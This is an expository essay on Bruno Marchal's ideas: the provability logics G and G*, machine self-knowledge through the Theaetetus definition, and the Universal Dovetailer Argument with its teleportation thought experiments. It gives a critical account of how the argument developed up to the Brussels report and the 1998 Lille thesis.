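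In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that two systems of modal logic capture all the facts of this kind, as far as we can express them with □, ◊ and the ordinary connectives. G contains what the machine can prove about its own provability. Besides ordinary propositional logic, it has three axioms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □A → □□A
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem as a formula.

It also has two rules. From A and A → B we may infer B, and from A we may infer □A.

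G* contains what is true of a correct machine, meaning one that proves only truths. We obtain it by taking all the theorems of G, adding □A → A and keeping only the first rule. The second rule would make G* inconsistent. It would take us from □⊥ → ⊥ to □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's formula would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow.

| Formula | Meaning | In G? | In G*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◊⊤ → ¬□◊⊤ | If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove it | Yes | Yes |
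| ◊⊤ | The machine is consistent | No | Yes |
| □p → p, for every p | Whatever the machine proves is true | No | Yes |
| ◊□⊥ | The machine cannot refute its own inconsistency | No | Yes |

A mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula belongs to G or to G*. So an ordinary program can list truths about a machine that the machine cannot prove. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because whoever uses the list assumes that the machine is correct, which the machine cannot prove.

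Marchal calls G* the machine's "guardian angel". He adds that the machine may guess some of these truths and keep them as bets. It may also adopt one as a new axiom, but then it becomes a different machine, with a new consistency statement that it cannot prove.

### The dreaming machine

The talk of dreaming machines is based on the last line of the table. A consistent machine cannot prove that it is consistent, so it can suppose that it is inconsistent without contradicting anything it has proved. Marchal comments that the machine "could be wrong or dreaming", and suggests reading ◊⊤, with a grain of salt, as "I am awake". Löb's theorem extends the doubt to particular claims. The machine can prove □p → p only if it has already proved p, so it cannot guarantee in advance that a proof of a claim it has not yet proved would be sound.

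Marchal got the idea from an asymmetry in dreams. When we are awake, we can never be certain of it, but when we dream, we sometimes realise that we are dreaming. The logic reproduces this, because a consistent machine cannot prove its consistency, while an inconsistent machine can prove its inconsistency. But an inconsistent machine can do so only because it can prove everything, including that it is consistent, whereas somebody who realises that she is dreaming has noticed one particular fact.

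Being mistaken is also different from being inconsistent. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the new system is still consistent, although it has a false theorem. Marchal sometimes defines a consistent machine as one that proves nothing false, which hides this difference. Many dreams, like the new system, are false but free of contradiction, so correctness may be a better model of being awake than consistency.

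The 1992 title may also refer to the histories that programs generate. Marchal calls these "machine dreams" in the memoir, as part of his later argument about physics.

### Consistency and survival

The memoir proposes an analogy between "I am consistent", "I survived" and "I am conscious". Even if the amoeba survives its division, neither half can prove it. Similarly, the machine can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

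The analogy helps Marchal answer the obvious objection that people cannot reason rigorously about something they cannot communicate. G and G* rigorously describe truths that a machine cannot prove, so such reasoning is free of contradiction in at least one case.

But sharing a logical form is a weak connection. The statement "I am silent" also has this form, since I cannot assert it if it is true, but that does not make silence a kind of consciousness. Marchal says in a footnote that he does not identify consciousness with consistency. He suggests only that modal axioms may capture some features the two share.

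The two cases also differ. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can, so the limit applies to what a machine can prove about itself. According to Marchal, though, nobody, however clever, can establish the amoeba's survival in the third person. Nothing in the logic corresponds to this stronger claim.

Marchal also treats honest communication as formal proof in order to apply the theorems to people. If I am a correct machine of the right kind, then I cannot communicate some truths about myself in this sense. Showing that my survival is one of these truths requires a further argument.

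### Knowing as proving something true

Provability is a poor model of knowledge, as Gödel noted in 1933. Someone can believe that the Earth is flat, but cannot know it, because whatever we know is true. A machine cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so provability (□) behaves more like belief.

Marchal takes his remedy from Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue in which Socrates examines, and eventually rejects, the proposal that knowledge is true judgement with an account. In Marchal's version, a machine knows p when p is provable, and p. If we write Kp for this,

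Kp = □p ∧ p,

where ∧ means "and". It is important that he writes "and p" rather than "and p is true", because the machine cannot define truth. It can, however, form the sentence "□p and p" separately for each p. It can then prove Kp → p trivially, and whenever it proves p it can also prove Kp.

No single formula of arithmetic can define knowledge for all sentences. If one did, diagonalisation would give a sentence k equivalent to "I do not know k". The machine could prove that if it knows k, then k is both true and false. So it could prove that it does not know k, which is equivalent to k. Having proved k, it could prove that it knows k, and would contradict itself. Marchal argues that this shows only that arithmetic cannot define knowledge, whether the knower is a machine or not. He is replying to people who have concluded from it that machines cannot know anything.

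George Boolos, Robert Goldblatt, and A. V. Kuznetsov with A. Muravitsky had studied this notion independently in the late 1970s and found its complete logic, called S4Grz. The machine can prove every general law about K that is true of it, so there is no gap between truth and proof here. For a correct machine, □p and Kp hold of exactly the same sentences, but the machine cannot prove this.

Marchal uses this difference to model the third and first person. In □p, the machine refers to itself through a coded description, which would fit an exact duplicate equally well. Kp also requires p to be true. This requirement captures something about a knower that a description leaves out, but the first person in the Toulouse thought experiment was somebody who found herself in one city, and the definition of K does not mention experience. The definition is also too broad for machines that are not correct,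 since a machine that reached a truth by luck from a false axiom would count as knowing it.

Marchal's 1986 diary mentions using the *Theaetetus* to capture the first and third person. He worked out the arithmetical version at IRIDIA, where he started in January 1987. In the memoir, the earliest text he connects with this version is *Conscience et mécanisme*, where he applies it to dreaming and waking. He does not say in the memoir whether the papers of 1991 and 1992 contained the definition, so its first appearance in print is uncertain.

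## The Universal Dovetailer and the Brussels report, to 1995

In *Conscience et mécanisme*, Marchal also claims that physics must follow from the psychology of machines. His argument uses a program called the Universal Dovetailer, which generates all programs and runs them, a little of each at a time.

### Running every program

Delahaye gives the algorithm in his 1998 column for Pour la Science, where the program is a *déployeur universel*. Choose a programming language and list its programs, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length. Run program 1 for one second. Then run programs 1 and 2 for a second each, then programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on:

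1, 12, 123, 1234, …

Each program continues from where it stopped. After four rounds the dovetailer has run ten slices, four of them for program 1 and one for program 4. After n rounds it has run n(n + 1)/2 slices. Program 1,000 therefore waits nearly six days for its first second, and program 1,000,000 waits nearly 16,000 years. Marchal has written dovetailers, which are not especially hard to write, but Delahaye remarks that one has to stop them before anything interesting happens.

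The dovetailer would get stuck if it used the simpler schedule of running each program to the end before starting the next, because the first program that never halts would block every program after it. It can't skip such programs, because no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Marchal traces this difficulty to Kleene's diagonal argument, since any complete list of the computable functions includes some that give no answer for certain inputs. Under the interleaved schedule, a program that never halts takes up only one second per round and doesn't block the others.

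Marchal compares the dovetailer to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. If digital mechanism is true, the dovetailer also produces every possible reader and the readers' dreams. Delahaye's explanation is that if a person's mind is equivalent to a program, some slice will eventually do what that person's brain is doing now. The program needn't simulate the rest of the world if it supplies the right nerve impulses. When its second is up, the simulated experience stops, and it resumes in the next round without the person noticing the gap.

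The dovetailer will produce the same state of mind infinitely often. One can always lengthen a program by adding instructions that do nothing, so infinitely many programs carry out the same computation. The dovetailer is also a program, so it will run a slower copy of itself, which runs every program again.

### From paradox to argument

Marchal first called this the "RE paradox". RE stands for "recursively enumerable", the technical term for a collection that a machine can generate item by item. In the memoir he says he has no date for it. At first he took it, like the movie graph, as a difficulty for mechanism, but quantum mechanics helped change his mind.

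In the usual formulation of quantum mechanics, a system that nobody observes evolves deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation, which describes a wave covering all the possible results of a measurement. When somebody makes the measurement, the wave collapses at random to one result. John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner proposed that consciousness causes the collapse. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that the wave never collapses and that the equation also applies to the observer, whom he treated as a machine with a memory. If an observer checks which of two holes an electron passes through, the equation then describes one observer who remembers seeing it at the first hole and another who remembers seeing it at the second. Each remembers a single result, so each will report a collapse.

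Everett's observer is in much the same position as the traveller whom a teleporter sends to two cities. By the time he wrote his 1986 diary, Marchal had realised that the dovetailer generalises Everett's picture. He reasoned that the solutions of Schrödinger's equation are computable, so a program that generates all computations will also generate Everett's histories. The strange consequences of mechanism now seemed to him similar in kind to those of quantum mechanics and no stranger. He began to read both as arguments for the reversal.

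That is a reason to take the consequences seriously, but it doesn't explain why we should find ourselves in a quantum history rather than in one of the countless others the dovetailer generates.

The dovetailer appears in the Brussels report, but Marchal may have described it earlier, in one of his papers from 1988 to 1992. He gives 1988 as the publication date of the movie graph but gives no publication date for the dovetailer.

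### Delayed and virtual copies

By 2000 Marchal had arranged the argument as a proof in steps. He posted a version to a mailing list in January, and *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (Marchal, 2000) describes the argument as a proof that computationalism entails the reversal of physics and psychology. The version in the memoir comes from a talk he gave in Dubrovnik that April.

A machine in Brussels scans and destroys the traveller and sends the record to Marseille, where the operator stores it for a year before rebuilding her. The booth has no windows and its satellite receiver shows only her position, so her diary entry on arrival will be the same as if there had been no delay. So if she is sent to both Washington and Moscow, and the Moscow machine waits a year before rebuilding her, the delay cannot affect how likely she should think she is to find herself in each city.

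In the next case the scanner leaves her unharmed in Brussels while a machine in Lille builds a copy. Marchal treats this as another duplication because, for a mechanist, not being destroyed is equivalent to being destroyed and rebuilt on the spot without delay. Before the scan she should therefore be as uncertain between Brussels and Lille as she was between Washington and Moscow. She has already agreed to travel by teleporter, so she can't say that her survival requires the same matter. That rules out one defense of the intuition many people will have, that she stays in Brussels and the woman in Lille is somebody else. She could still hold that the original body takes priority whenever there is one, though the two diaries would contain no evidence for this.

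The surroundings could be simulated too. If a computer simulates them precisely enough, a copy who wakes up inside the simulation cannot tell them from real ones. This is the old argument that we can never be certain we are awake, with virtual reality in place of the dream.

Marchal combines these cases in one rule. Whatever weights the traveller should give her possible next experiences, those weights do not depend on where or when the copies exist, or on whether their surroundings are real or virtual.

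### The pencil

Now suppose that the universe never runs out of space or time, and that a dovetailer runs forever somewhere in it. I hold a pencil above a desk and am about to let go. I expect it to fall, because pencils always have, or because I know about gravity.

But the dovetailer will reach my present state infinitely many times and continue it in every way that a program can. By Marchal's rule, I can't ignore these copies of me just because they are virtual or far in the future. So what I should expect to see depends on all of them. If the pencil will almost certainly fall, that must be because it falls in almost all the continuations, in some suitable sense of "almost all". To make that precise, we need a measure, which assigns weights to sets of histories much as length assigns sizes to parts of a line.

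In this reversal, physics becomes the study of what machines in a given state should expect to observe, and so a branch of their psychology. Marchal also concludes that the appearance of matter comes from consciousness. He restricts the claim to laws that hold for every observer. He classes the existence of the Moon, for instance, as geography rather than a law of physics.

The argument doesn't depend on the substitution level. Even if a copy of my brain must include every molecule, or part of my environment as well, the dovetailer will still run the required computation, only later. Computations that agree about me down to my substitution level may differ below it, so if I examine my surroundings more finely than that level, I should find signs of many histories at once. Marchal suggests that quantum phenomena may be such signs.

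Marchal uses the duplication of whole populations to answer the objection that each of us would then be alone in a private dream. If a machine copies a group of people together, they share the same uncertain outcome and can compare their observations of it, as physicists do in a laboratory.

He also asks readers, as an exercise, to show that a dovetailer that runs forever implies "a form of immortality". The idea is presumably that every state has some continuation, similar to his 1963 argument that an amoeba that survives one division survives them all.

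Only some of these steps are attested by 1995:

| Part of the argument | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|
| A program that generates every history | 1986 diary, according to the memoir |
| Two copies and no certain prediction | Toulouse paper of 1988, as Marchal later cites it |
| The movie graph | 1984 diary, according to the memoir; in print in the Toulouse paper of 1988 |
| Dreams that pass for waking life | Brussels report |
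| Physics from the psychology of machines | Brussels report |
| Gaps in a computation that nobody inside notices | Delahaye, January 1998 |
| The general rule about delays, places and virtual settings | Version of April 2000 |

The later entries are only upper limits. The 1998 thesis has a chapter on the dovetailer argument, and the Brussels report may well contain some of the same steps. The memoir's exact wording is not evidence for either.

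### Does anybody have to run it?

The obvious objection is that no dovetailer will ever run forever. If the universe is too small or ends too soon, the copies that cause the problem never exist, and the pencil falls for the usual reasons.

One of Marchal's replies appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need. If we can derive the laws of physics from computations alone, we don't need to assume a material universe as well. In a mailing-list message of July 1999, Marchal says that, with the razor, the dovetailer argument is nearly enough by itself. But this reply works only if the derivation succeeds, and he had not completed it.

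His other reply is the movie graph, which he uses in the later work to make the physical dovetailer unnecessary. In *Objections et raffinements*, in the online edition of the Lille thesis, Marchal (1999) places it under the heading "elimination of the extravagant hypothesis". He concludes from the movie graph that consciousness belongs to the computation, whether or not anything physical carries it out. If so, assuming a small universe does not avoid his argument, because the computations still exist in arithmetic.

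A machine can check the sentence "There is a number n such that program p is in state s after n steps" for any particular n by running p for n steps. Logicians call sentences of this form Σ₁ (pronounced "sigma one"), and a universal machine can prove every true one by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an n that works. The true Σ₁ sentences therefore describe everything the dovetailer would ever do. According to the memoir, Marchal's 1986 diary already mentions modelling the dovetailer this way.

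I can accept that such a sentence is true and still doubt that its truth gives anybody an experience. A true description of a computation might be no more conscious than a true description of a fire is hot. Marchal can reply that the movie graph has ruled out physical activity, the obvious candidate for what is missing. So this step is only as strong as the movie graph, and he wrote in 2000 that he was no longer satisfied with his presentation of it and found Maudlin's better in some respects. But Maudlin gave up computationalism instead of physical supervenience, and Marchal complains that Maudlin missed the reversal because he didn't notice that the argument works at any substitution level.

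Standish thinks that the movie graph's conflict with materialism disappears if there are many universes, but he reaches Marchal's conclusion by a different route. He argues that in that case fundamental matter would have no influence on what anyone observes, and that observations must follow from arithmetic. If he is right, materialists cannot avoid the reversal by appealing to many worlds.

### Counting endlessly many copies

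Delahaye imagines a machine that intercepts the traveller's record, keeps it, and builds a new copy of her every hour without end. He asks how likely she is to become copy number 1,432, or copy number 323,846,264,338. He answers that no theory of probability seems to fit, and that the indeterminism is so severe that one can't even speak of probabilities.

Infinitely many copies cannot all be equally likely. If each has the same probability above zero, the total for enough of them exceeds 1, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero. Unequal probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do add up to 1, but they favour the early copies, which Marchal's rule about delays forbids.

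In the memoir Marchal allows that the right way to quantify the traveller's uncertainty may be a distribution of belief or something else, instead of a probability. He looks for a measure on whole histories instead of numbered copies, which helps in a simple case. Suppose the journeys to Washington and Moscow go on for ever. We can give weight 1/2 to all the diaries that begin with W, 1/4 to those that begin with WM, and in general 1/2ⁿ to those that begin with any particular n letters. Each endless diary has weight 0, but the total weight is 1, and all of it belongs to the diaries in which half the letters are W in the long run.

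There are more such diaries than any list can contain, but the dovetailer can still produce them. It can write 0.0 and 0.1, then 0.00, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11, and so on, so every endless string of digits grows step by step. Marchal points out that this doesn't contradict Georg Cantor's theorem that nobody can list all the real numbers, because the program never completes such a list.

So an infinity of continuations doesn't rule out a measure. The even splits in this example suggest one, but the dovetailer's programs have no such structure. We could give shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Church's thesis was supposed to make the choice of machine irrelevant. Delahaye's objection therefore applies until somebody finds the measure and shows why it is the right one.

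Even then, the measure might predict nonsense. In some continuations the pencil rises and turns into a flying pig, or into the white rabbit from *Alice in Wonderland*. If these histories have much weight, mechanism predicts chaos, and ordinary experience is evidence against it. Marchal admits that the indeterminism looks too strong at first sight and says that the correct physics has yet to be extracted. In the 1999 message he suggests, with a question mark, that the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had also arrived at the reversal but had not seen the measure problem.

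He finds some encouragement in the resemblance to quantum mechanics. First-person indeterminacy looks like quantum chance, and a distant copy can change what the traveller should expect here. There is also a more technical resemblance, in logic. Delahaye reports that Marchal had developed a logic from the study of what machines can prove, and that it resembles the one Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann had proposed for quantum measurements. In their logic, "A and (B or C)" is not always equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", as it is in ordinary logic. He considers it too early to say whether this resemblance is the beginning of a derivation of physics. Even a shared logic would be far from a measure that could be used to predict how pencils behave.

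### Functionalism and arithmetic

Delahaye also points out that the dovetailer argument relies on functionalism as well as on the claim that I am a digital machine. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on what they are made of. He finds this reasonable because the alternative seems to him a return to vitalism, the old belief that living things need some special ingredient.

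Marchal includes the assumption in the hypothesis. In the memoir, the mechanist bets that she would survive a functional replacement of her parts, and that her new body could even be virtual. Anyone who accepts that wording has accepted what the dovetailer requires. But Monsieur Martin, in accepting an artificial brain, might trust a device in his skull whose parts act on one another as his neurons did, and still doubt that he would survive as a program that runs for one second in each round of an ever longer schedule.

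The other assumption is arithmetical realism, the view that the truths of arithmetic hold independently of us. Delahaye thinks it is hard to reject if it concerns only numbers and programs. He notes, though, that the intuitionists do reject it, because they treat mathematics as a construction of the mind. He says that anyone who finds the conclusion incredible must give up at least one of the hypotheses, perhaps arithmetical realism.

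Marchal defends the independence of arithmetical truth mainly against conventionalists, who regard mathematical statements as conventions. The Pythagoreans are said to have hidden the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and he asks why anybody would hide a convention. The story shows that mathematicians can dislike their results and be unable to change them. But the same is true of chess players who discover that they are losing, even though the rules of chess are conventions. Marchal's conclusion also requires that some arithmetical truths be enough for experience.

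### The report and the Lille thesis

*Conscience et mécanisme* has nine main sections, numbered 1.1 to 3.3, plus an introduction and a recapitulation. In the 2004 message announcing that it was online, Marchal explains that the first seven develop a theory of consciousness from the computationalist hypothesis. The last two, 3.2 and 3.3, use this theory to state the mind-body problem in arithmetical terms, and also contain the reversal. In the memoir, he refers readers to the report for a detailed treatment of Gödel's theorems and mechanism, and for the argument from dreams.

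Marchal never defended the report as a thesis in Brussels, and he jokes in the message that nobody attacked it either. In his column, Delahaye mentions the trouble Marchal had getting his work recognised, and blames the division of universities into disciplines that ignore or despise one another. He jokes that it is easier to win acceptance for a precise but pointless study of how the wind affects the sex lives of one-legged ants on Easter Island. His reading list includes *Calcul, physique et cognition*, a research report that Marchal issued in 1997 at Delahaye's computing laboratory in Lille.

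Marchal defended a thesis in Lille in 1998 and won one of that year's university research prizes from the newspaper *Le Monde*. He describes the thesis as essentially a concise presentation of sections 3.2 and 3.3 of the Brussels report. It can omit the first seven because it simply defines a machine's psychology as what a correct machine can say about itself, a definition the report defends at length.
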